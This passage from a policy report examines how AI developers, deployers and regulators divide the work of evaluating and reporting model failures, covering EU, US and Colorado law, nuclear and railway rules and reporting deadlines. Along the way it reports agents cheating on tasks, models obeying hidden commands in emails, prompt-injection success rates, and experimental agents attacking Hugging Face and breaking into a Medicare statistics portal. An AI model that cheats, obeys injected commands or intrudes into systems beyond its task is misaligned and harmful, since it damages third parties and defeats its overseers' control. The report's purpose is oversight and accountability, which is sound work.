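A deployer with early access can run its tests on the old and new versions side by side before customers depend on the new one. It will see which tasks the new version does better or worse, but not why. It may also find a problem while the developer still has time to correct it. The developer may adjust a classifier before the release, so the deployer should repeat at least some tests afterwards.

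### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Deployers can also consult public test results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models in early December 2026. Its subjects include jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, prompt injection, sycophancy and cheating by agents.

| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating by agents |
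|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The jailbreak figures give the chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. A deployer can use such results to judge whether a new version or another supplier's model is likely to be less prone to a particular type of failure. The deployer should look up the exact model, because another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

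The success rate of a single attack understates the danger from a persistent attacker, and it isn't enough to work out how often repeated attempts will succeed. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported by The Decoder, a single strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 attempts would have been above 99%, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently and others hardly at all.

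Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but a deployer can't run the same tests on its own product or check how closely they resemble the way the product is used.

Gray Swan also works with the companies it rates. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers evaluations they can cite when they release a model. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from British and American government testing bodies, co-wrote the report on a large public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). These ties are a reason to compare the tracker's results with those of testers who have no such customers, though they don't show that the tracker's results are biased.

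### What EU law requires developers to tell

The main rule is Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 53*, online text). It requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, and keep it up to date, for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that one model may form the basis for a range of downstream systems, whose makers need to understand it.

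The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation developers give deployers, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence, and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include known failures, failure rates, repairs or changes to classifiers, so a developer could supply every item without disclosing that the model obeyed hidden commands. Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer's evaluation results go into separate documentation that authorities can request.

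A deployer could argue that a serious failure is one of the model's limitations, so the developer has to add it to the documentation. This is a reasonable reading, but the developer could answer that the details are trade secrets, which the article protects. Signatories to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to keeping the documentation current and giving relevant information to the companies that build on their models. A developer may rely on such a code to show compliance until a harmonised European standard is available.

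Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they believe its developer has broken these rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. That information may be hard to get when the complaint is that the developer withheld it. A hospital that buys a finished support agent is in a weaker position, because Article 53(1)(b) covers companies that build AI systems, so the hospital would have to ask its supplier.

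### What US regulators tell banks

Banks have long used models from suppliers that keep their code secret. The main US guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, dated from 2011. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's article *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The replacement, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its principles still apply when a supplier withholds a model's code, data or method from a bank. Sound practice is for the bank to learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and to have its own staff or outsiders validate it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. If it urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it should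 consider controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

This approach suits a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted. A bank that used an email agent would have to create the outcome data itself by checking what the agent sent and to whom, for example in a sample of messages.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the models that most need this treatment, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. A bank's general risk management is supposed to cover them instead. Even for other models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) for a request for information on banks'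 use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves. In the meantime, the guidance does not stop a bank from applying its principles on supplier models to a language model.

### Internals without a supplier

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has most of the access that other deployers lack. It can read the model's full reasoning, record its activations and control every change to the serving software. It can also use the weights to search for new triggers, or fine-tune a copy to see whether a suppressed tendency returns. It usually doesn't have the training data, so it may find where in the model a failure arises but not which data caused it.

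A deployer of an open model often has no supplier to ask. The developer may have published the weights and moved on to other work, with no contract with anyone who uses them. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks and shares how people use open models, so the developer may not hear about failures in other deployments. The documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to free and open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

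Examining a model's internals also takes specialist skills that a company with three programmers is unlikely to have. Such a company could hire an outside evaluator, perhaps together with other companies that use the same model. Since they can all obtain the same weights, any of them could later repeat the evaluator's analysis, which customers of a hosted model can't do.

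## Who should carry out and pay for each evaluation

Companies that run the same open-weight model can split the cost of one outside evaluation, but customers of a hosted model rarely have such an arrangement. The developer decides how far to investigate a failure and each deployer decides what to do with the result, but there may be no one who does the work between those two decisions.

### Four tests for assigning a task

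Who should carry out an evaluation depends mostly on who has the information, who can act on the result, and who can do the work most cheaply. Profit from the model or product matters more in deciding who should pay, and that can be a different party. For example, a developer could pay an outside evaluator to do a generic analysis that deployers would not trust the developer to do itself.

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
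|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure, find its triggers, measure what reduces it | The developer | It has the weights and older versions, and one analysis serves everyone |
| Pass the advisory on | Each company that resells the model or builds it into a product for sale | Only that company knows its customers |
| Test a finished product that many customers buy | The product's maker | One test serves all of those customers |
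| Check permissions, data and working practices | The organisation that uses the product | Only that organisation can see and change them |

The tests can point to different parties. The developer of a free open-weight model may earn nothing from the people who run it, so there is less reason to make the developer pay for a long investigation. But the developer may be the only organisation that knows how the model was trained, and publishing what it knows would cost little.

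Many legal scholars argue that the cost of a harm should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. With a shared model, that party depends on the failure. Only the developer can correct a training reward that favours flattery. But if an email agent follows strangers' instructions, the agent's maker may be able to prevent most of the damage in an afternoon by blocking messages to new addresses.

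### What the split saves

Suppose 10,000 deployers use a model with a newly discovered failure. The developer needs 400 hours for a generic analysis, and each deployer then needs 20 hours to evaluate its own use. Without the generic analysis, each deployer needs 100 hours to reproduce the failure and find the triggers itself. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Developer's hours | Deployers' hours | Total |
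|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployer works alone | 0 | 10,000 × 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Generic analysis, then 20 hours each | 400 | 10,000 × 20 | 200,400 |
| Generic analysis, 2 hours' screening each, then 18 more hours for the 1,000 uses not cleared | 400 | 20,000 + 18,000 | 38,400 |
| Generic analysis only | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The generic analysis cuts the total by about 80%, and on these figures it saves time with six or more deployers. Screening cuts the total much further, but only if the developer has described the triggers well enough for most deployers to rule themselves out in two hours.

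The cost in the last row looks low because it leaves out the harm. Suppose the failure is dangerous in 200 of the 10,000 products. The generic analysis cannot identify which ones. If every deployer carries on as before, 200 dangerous products stay in use, but if they all switch off the affected feature, 9,800 products lose it unnecessarily.

The deployers spend 200,000 hours to find those 200 products, or 1,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, that is $100,000 per dangerous product, or $19,000 with screening. This would be worth paying if the products leaked patient records, but not if they occasionally spoiled a letter. The calculation also assumes that the evaluations find every dangerous product, but real evaluations will miss some.

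The developer does only 0.2% of the work in the second arrangement, but it strongly affects how much work the deployers have to do. If another 400 hours of its time cut each deployer's work from 20 hours to 15, deployers would save 50,000 hours in total. With 10,000 deployers, one extra hour of the developer's time reduces total work if it saves each of them more than 0.36 seconds. However, the developer spends that hour and the deployers get the benefit, so a developer that considers only its own budget will stop too early.

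At $100 an hour, the generic analysis costs $40,000, or $4 per deployer, which the developer could recover through its prices. Who pays for it matters much less than whether somebody does it properly. The argument about money is mostly about the deployers' share, which costs $20 million.

### The nuclear industry's rule

US nuclear regulation has the fullest existing rule for dividing up evaluation work. Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1977, applies to operators of nuclear facilities and to suppliers of "basic components", the parts and services on which a facility's safety depends. A delivered component that departs from the technical requirements in its purchase documents has a "deviation". If an evaluation finds that the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, it counts as a defect, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must be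 told.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a company that discovers a deviation must evaluate it within 60 days. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report that describes the deviation and gives a date for completing the evaluation. If a supplier finds that it cannot evaluate the deviation, for example because the danger depends on where the purchaser installed the part, it must inform purchasers within five working days of finding this, so that they can evaluate it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991) lists a time limit for this handover among that year's changes to the rule.

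*Revision 1 to NRC Responses to 10 CFR Part 21* (Cleavenger, 2009) collects the NRC's answers to questions from an industry workshop. One participant's software supplier had refused to accept Part 21, claiming that it did not sell a basic component and was in no position to evaluate how customers used its software. The NRC replied that a supplier that refuses to accept Part 21 cannot supply its product as a basic component.

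Another participant asked about software suppliers that find a deviation but don't know whether customers have used the software. The NRC answered that such a supplier meets its obligation by informing its customers within five working days. A supplier that cannot judge the consequences may therefore leave the evaluation to its customers, but it must tell them what it found. This principle would suit AI developers, who can't judge the consequences either.

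In that answer, the five days run from the discovery of the deviation, but under the regulation they run from when the supplier concludes that it cannot evaluate the deviation. Another answer in the same document follows the regulation and adds that a supplier that already knows it cannot do the evaluation is not allowed to wait out the 60 days first.

The duty passes down the supply chain one company at a time. A parts maker that cannot evaluate a deviation tells the company that bought the part, and that company must tell the plant. Cleavenger also states that a plant operator cannot release the supplier of a basic component from Part 21 by contract, so even a purchaser with little bargaining power keeps its right to be told.

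The rule has had gaps for decades. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) noted that the regulation did not specify what information a supplier had to provide when it left an evaluation to its customers, or require the supplier to stay involved. Inspectors had found suppliers that emailed customers about a departure from the requirements without identifying it as a deviation. NRC staff considered requiring a written notice that described the problem, the potential hazard, the number and location of the affected parts, and any advice. They also considered keeping the supplier partly responsible until the problem was resolved. The text in force in July 2026 contains neither change.

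Information can also fail to reach the supplier. A plant operator that finds a deviation and decides it is harmless in its own plant has satisfied the rule and need not tell the supplier. Other plants may use the same part where the deviation is dangerous, and they may never hear of it. The NRC staff thought that requiring operators to tell the supplier would probably add work for little gain in safety, and preferred to encourage such reports as good practice. The gain is likely to be greater with a shared AI model. If the maker of a drafting assistant notices that the model obeys hidden commands, one message to the developer could lead to a warning for thousands of other deployers, including the makers of email agents.

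### Why Part 21 fits AI only partly

A nuclear supplier can recognise a deviation because the purchase documents contain technical requirements. Customers usually buy access to a language model without a specification of how it must behave, so a developer could argue that a model that flatters its users has not deviated from any requirement. An AI version of the rule would need a different trigger, such as behaviour outside what the developer intended or stated.

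Part 21 also binds only suppliers that sell something for use in safety. A plant may buy an ordinary commercial part and have it "dedicated", which means that a company checks that the part is good enough for a safety function. The dedicating company then has to evaluate deviations, and the part's original maker has no duties under Part 21. A general-purpose model resembles an ordinary commercial part more than a basic component. If AI law copied this arrangement, a company that turned such a model into a hospital agent would be solely responsible for evaluating its failures. But that company could not examine the weights of a hosted model the way a company that dedicates a valve can measure it and test its material.

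If every nuclear supplier passes the evaluation on, it reaches a plant operator with an engineering staff and a licence to protect. An AI supply chain may end with a user such as a dentist, who probably has no engineers to do the evaluation.

### Railways and owners' groups

Railway engineers divide the work of evaluation before a failure occurs. EN 50129, the European safety standard for electronic signalling systems, distinguishes three levels of safety case. A generic product case covers a device, such as a train detector, wherever a railway installs it. A generic application case covers a type of use, such as level crossings. A specific application case covers one installation, such as the crossing on a particular road.

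The cases are linked by safety-related application conditions, the conditions under which a product has been shown to be safe. The maker of the train detector, for example, might show that it is safe only within a certain temperature range and with a yearly inspection. The engineers responsible for the crossing then show that their installation meets each condition, without repeating the maker's analysis. Alternatively, they can pass on a condition such as the yearly inspection to the crossing's operators, who then have to arrange it.

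An AI advisory could use the same method. A developer might report that a repair holds if the model has fewer than ten tools and no access to unread email, and each deployer would check those conditions. Stating the conditions is better than giving a general assurance that the repair works. But a train detector has one specified function and its maker can list most of the ways it might fail, which nobody can do for a model that writes letters, answers medical questions and operates software. A hosted model may also change after a deployer has checked the conditions, whereas a railway can keep the same approved device for years.

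The middle level may be the most useful to borrow. There are far fewer types of AI product than individual products, so somebody could write a generic application case for email agents and let each maker show how its own agent differs.

In the nuclear industry, owners' groups do comparable work. Owners of reactors of a similar design belong to a group that commissions one analysis of a shared problem and divides the cost among them. The group can submit its analysis to the NRC as a topical report. Once the NRC has approved the method, an operator can rely on it after showing that its plant meets the stated limits and conditions.

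These groups have advantages that deployers of an AI model lack. Their members are few, know one another, can afford specialists, and have long relationships with the companies that designed their reactors. They also mostly do not compete for the same customers, whereas two companies that sell email agents do, and each may hesitate to show the other how its product fails. Thousands of small deployers may not know which other companies use the same model.

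### What EU law assigns

Articles 25 and 26 of the EU's AI Act divide responsibilities for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. The Act treats a system as separate from the model inside it, so a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses it is the deployer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the tool's provider will have most of the duties, including managing risks and correcting problems.

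Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

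Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule for shared models. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maker of a hiring tool could use this to demand failure rates and notice of repairs. But the two companies negotiate the details themselves, and a start-up has little power over the developer of a leading model.

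Under Article 26, an employer that deploys the hiring tool will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used correctly, it will have to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Serious incidents have separate reporting rules.

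The information therefore has to flow in both directions, which closes a gap in the nuclear rule. But Article 26 does not require the employer to run a new evaluation each time someone discovers a failure in the model, and it covers only high-risk systems. An email agent that leaks invoices would normally fall outside both articles, even if it caused serious damage. The documentation duties in Article 53 apply to the model's developer whether or not the final product is high-risk.

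### What Colorado's new act assigns

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and risks, along with instructions for monitoring it and reviewing its results.

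The developer must also notify deployers "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. A material update can be a change to a model's parameters or default settings that is likely to affect its results. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

A newly discovered failure does not involve an update, so it is unclear whether the developer must announce it. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer could argue that the failure is one of the limitations the developer must report. The developer could still dispute what counts as a reasonable time for reporting it.

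The developer of the underlying model may have no duties under the act. The act covers component makers only if they designed, marketed or contracted the component for such decisions, and it excludes a company that did not actually know its component had become part of a tool. It also exempts technology that converses in natural language to provide information, as long as nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits using it for them. In Colorado, the maker of a hiring tool would normally count as the developer and would have to get information about the underlying model through a contract.

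If somebody sues over unlawful discrimination, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants lower and a court awards $100,000. If the court finds the developer 70% at fault for ignoring its own tests and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring complaints, the developer's share would be $70,000. The developer is liable only to the extent the employer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

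The act also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discriminatory acts, unless the developer met its documentation duties and the deployer used the tool in an unintended way. A large developer therefore can't simply use its standard contract to make customers pay for its share of the fault. Companies can still insure against the liability.

These rules on fault give developers and deployers a reason to evaluate, because a company that ignored a known failure will find it hard to argue that it was blameless. But the rules apply only to discrimination, and a tool that rejects applicants at random because of a server bug could do as much harm without discriminating against anyone.

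The act's starting date is more certain than the date when the state can begin enforcing it. Colorado's Department of Law adopted rules for the act on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). But xAI (now SpaceXAI) had sued over Colorado's earlier AI act, and the court's order in that case also covers the replacement. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules' final adoption to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court decides on that request. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) adds that the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before that date, but that people can still sue for discrimination in the meantime.

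### The act that Colorado repealed

The earlier act, from 2024, never took effect, but it had a firmer rule about newly discovered failures. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, developers would have had to tell the attorney general and known deployers about risks of algorithmic discrimination. This applied when a developer discovered that its system had caused such discrimination or probably had, or received a credible report of this from a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) postponed the act to June 2026 but kept the requirement to give notice without unreasonable delay and within 90 days.

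| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the developer's notice | Discovery or a credible report of discrimination | A material update, or a change in use, limitations or risk mitigation |
| Time limit | 90 days | A reasonable time |
| Who receives it | Attorney general and known deployers | Deployers |
| Deployer's regular evaluation | Yearly impact assessment | None |

The 2024 act would have suited a response to failures better, because its 90-day deadline ran from the discovery of a problem and a report from one deployer could lead to a warning for the rest. But 90 days is a long time to leave a faulty tool in use, and the duty covered only discrimination, whereas the new notice covers any change that materially affects a tool's results. As Jones Walker points out, Colorado also dropped the requirement for deployers to have a risk management programme and complete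 a yearly impact assessment. Under the new act, a deployer has to inform people, keep records, correct data and offer human review where commercially reasonable, but it doesn't have to test the tool.

### What contracts assign to customers

Where no statute applies, the contract determines who is responsible for an evaluation. Developers' standard terms for API access typically make the customer responsible for evaluating the model for its specific use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms, for example, have made customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their use, including whether a person should review them first. Such terms usually exclude any guarantee that the service is error-free and limit the developer's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year.

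The customer can reasonably be expected to judge its own use. But standard terms don't usually require the developer to supply a generic analysis when it discovers a failure, so the customer has no right to the information it needs to make that judgment. The liability limit also means the developer has little to lose in any one case. If a clinic pays $200 a month for access and a leak costs it $50,000, it could recover at most $2,400, a year's fees.

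A deployer with enough bargaining power should ask the developer for a generic analysis of each confirmed failure within a fixed number of days, and for continued access to the faulty version while the deployer investigates. Most customers have to accept the standard terms, which is the best argument for making notice of failures a legal duty that customers cannot sign away, as it is for basic components in the nuclear industry.

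### Where the burden should fall

Some people would put most of the burden on developers. A developer earns money from every deployer, made the choices that produced the failure, and has information that no customer has. It also largely determines how much work its customers have to do. If it had to pay the $20 million cost of the deployers' 200,000 hours in the example, it would have a financial reason to describe triggers precisely, supply ready-made tests and prevent the next failure. It would not have that reason if it paid only for its own 400 hours.

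The model's developer does not control what it would be paying for. The maker of an email agent would have less reason to limit the agent's permissions if somebody else paid for the consequences. The developer would probably either raise its prices for everyone, so that the makers of drafting assistants subsidised riskier products, or prohibit the riskier uses. It might also demand to inspect its customers' prompts and data to protect itself.

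The argument for holding deployers responsible for how they use a model is that they control that use. The maker of the email agent decided that the agent could write to anyone, profits from that decision and can reverse it today. The developer can analyze the failure but cannot remove a permission that the deployer granted. A company that releases a product to the public should also know what the product can do, whoever made the parts. This argument is convincing for permissions, data and human checks, but much weaker for a failure that the developer knew about and the deployer had no way to discover.

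A pooled body could do work that is too specific for the developer and too repetitive for deployers. Suppose the 1,000 products that screening doesn't clear fall into 20 types. The body evaluates each type in 200 hours, and each maker then needs only 4 hours, instead of 18, to check that its product matches. The total falls from 38,400 hours to 28,400. The body could also afford specialists and negotiate with the developer for access that no single customer would get.

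The saving depends on how similar the products are, and two email agents with different permissions may have little in common. A company can also pay nothing and wait for the pool to publish its findings. A small charge on every customer's bill would prevent this free-riding. The pool's 4,000 hours would cost $400,000, or $40 for each of the 10,000 deployers. The body would still need the developer's generic analysis, and its members would have to trust it with details of their products.

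The most defensible arrangement is for the developer to carry out and pay for the general analysis and be required to share it, while each deployer evaluates its own use and pays for that. Where many deployers have similar products, it is also worth having them pool resources for evaluation. If harm still occurs, Colorado's approach of dividing responsibility by relative fault is sensible because it considers what each company knew and could have done. It would work better if it also covered failures other than discrimination.

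### Deployers that cannot evaluate at all

A dental practice that uses an email agent to schedule appointments may have nobody who can test the agent. Hiring a consultant for 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, which may be more than the practice pays for the agent in a year. The practice's small size does not reduce the risk to patients whose records could leak.

Lawmakers have tended to require less of small organisations. Colorado's 2024 act would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and impact assessment, provided they did not train the system on their own data, as National Law Review explained. The 2026 act has no such exemption, but it requires less of everyone. An exemption saves a small company money without making its product safer, so someone else needs to carry out the evaluation.

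The supplier of the finished product is usually the best candidate. If 500 dental practices use the same agent with the same settings, the supplier can evaluate it once and tell each practice what to check. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) reports that the rules Colorado proposed in August also set requirements for companies that, like this supplier, sit between the developer and the deployer.

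A small deployer can buy help without giving up its responsibility. Under the October draft of Colorado's rules, an employer that hired from a staffing firm's AI-generated shortlist remained responsible for compliance but could contract with the firm for assistance, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The same arrangement would suit the dental practice if its supplier can evaluate the agent and agrees to do so.

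Some small deployers have no such supplier because they built the product themselves, perhaps with a few lines of code and a model's API. Part 21 suggests a useful rule for them: a company that cannot do an evaluation should promptly tell somebody who can. A small deployer could tell the developer or a pooled body that it has an exposed use it cannot assess. Neither Colorado's act nor Article 26 requires this, and the developer would have no obligation to help.

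The deployer's safest choice is to switch off the affected feature until someone has evaluated its use. Developers can make that easier by writing advisories that deployers without technical staff can follow. A receptionist can follow an instruction to stop the agent from writing to new addresses, but can't assess the practice's exposure to indirect prompt injection.

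## Deadlines for notice, evaluation and correction

How soon a dental practice receives an advisory, and how soon the underlying failure is fixed, depends on four separate deadlines, some or all of which may not exist.

| Deadline | Who has to act | Events that could start it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | The developer, or the maker of a finished product | Suspicion, confirmation or harm |
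| Notice to deployers | The developer, then each intermediary | Suspicion, confirmation or harm |
| Use-specific evaluation | The deployer | The first notice, or the full generic analysis |
| Installation of the fix | The deployer, or the operator of a hosted model | The announcement of the fix, or its arrival on the deployer's platform |

### What starts the deadline

The event that starts a deadline usually matters more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer suspects on 4 March that its model obeys hidden commands in emails, and confirms it on 31 March. On 15 April, an attacker uses the weakness to steal a customer's invoices.

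| Rule | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|
| 15 days from suspicion | 19 March |
| 5 days from confirmation | 5 April |
| 2 days from harm | 17 April |

Deployers get the earliest notice under the longest limit. Under the two-day limit, they may not hear of the weakness until after somebody has lost data.

If the deadline starts when a developer confirms a failure, the developer can postpone it by investigating slowly. US securities law has a similar rule. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explained in September 2026. The securities regulator expects companies not to delay that decision unreasonably, but companies can dispute what counts as unreasonable.

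A notice deadline that starts at the first suspicion of a failure can produce too many false alarms. If a developer investigates 200 suspected failures a year and 10 are real, deployers would get 190 false alarms and might stop reading the notices. It would be better to start the deadline when the developer has good reason to think the failure is real, even if it can't yet explain the failure. The rule should also specify whose knowledge counts, because an engineer may recognise a failure weeks before the legal department hears of it.

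Deployers can take an interim measure as soon as they receive the first notice, but they can't evaluate much until they know the trigger conditions, so the time allowed for evaluation should start from the generic analysis. The time allowed for installing a fix should start on the day the fix reaches the deployer's platform. Anthropic's correction for misrouted requests took two weeks to roll out on Amazon's platform, so a two-week limit counted from the start of the rollout would have expired on the day the rollout finished.

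### Legal deadlines in December 2026

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Limit | What starts it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells a national authority or, in some cases, the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of a serious incident | Applies since August 2026, but to hardly any systems before December 2027 |
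| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models tell the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Awareness | Voluntary; applies since August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer tells a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and also informs users | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice; no number of days for users | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Reporting duties apply since September 2026 |
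| California, SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A large developer tells the state | 72 hours | Learning of a safety incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Article 73 limits come from the Act itself. The limits for the Code come from press reports, and those for the other three laws are commonly cited figures. A company that has to meet the limits in the Code or those three laws should check the current text first.

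The European Union's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, so a slow investigation can't postpone the report indefinitely. If somebody has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. Except for widespread infringements, the article applies only once a serious incident has occurred, so a dangerous failure that has not yet hurt anybody doesn't start the deadline.

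Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to try out changes to a faulty model therefore has a reason to report early. The operator of a hosted model should in any case keep a copy of the faulty version.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed three sections of a different chapter but left Article 73's date unchanged. The law firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not yet in force began to apply on 2 August unless the amendment postponed them. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from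 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to. Even afterwards, it will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on these reports. On 26 September it published only a draft for consultation (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

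The Code of Practice comes closest to a reporting rule for the developers of shared models, because it applies to the model and not to a finished product. One weakness is that a deadline that starts with awareness of an "incident" doesn't start if staff classify the event as something else. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an example. OpenAI had handled its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a security incident because it affected a third party, but it treated a separate incident involving a wiki as a research finding and did not disclose it for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, although The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the Code.

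The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs. It generally does not cover a language model sold only as an online service. If a company sells a phone app that depends on the company's own cloud model, the model may count as part of the app. If the app calls another developer's model, that developer probably has no duty to report. The law also concerns security, so a developer would not have to report an update that makes a model flatter its users.

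The two American state laws apply to a narrow range of events. The critical safety incidents covered by California's law mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A leak of invoices would not count. CNA found no broad federal duty for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, though members of Congress have proposed one.

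### Few of these deadlines help deployers

All five rules set a deadline for notifying a public authority, but none sets one for notifying deployers. Only the Cyber Resilience Act requires anyone to inform users. Suppose a hiring tool causes a serious incident because of a fault in the model inside it. Under Article 73, the tool's maker reports to the authority, which then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article does not require anyone to warn the makers of other tools that run on the same model.

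Other laws entitle deployers to information, but most set no fixed deadline. Colorado's new act requires notice of material updates within "a reasonable time". Under a duty the Omnibus added to the AI Act, a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one must be told about "known limitations and failure modes", but there is no time limit. The exceptions are the nuclear rule, which sets a deadline of five working days, and Colorado's repealed act, which set one of 90 days.

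Personal data is a partial exception. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, requires a company that processes such data for a customer to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum* reports that OpenAI promises in its contract with business customers to notify them of incidents involving their personal data, but questions whether the notice would leave them enough time to meet the 72-hour limit. A deployer would be entitled to notice if its agent leaked patient records because of a security breach at the developer, but not if its model had only begun to give worse medical advice.

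When a hidden-command failure is discovered, the makers of email agents need notice so they can remove their agents' permissions. A regulator can't do this for thousands of agents. Lawmakers still have reasons to require that regulators be notified first. A developer may not know who its deployers are, while a regulator is easy to reach and can keep a dangerous technique secret.

### The Medicare portal

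In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental agent that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the agent's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

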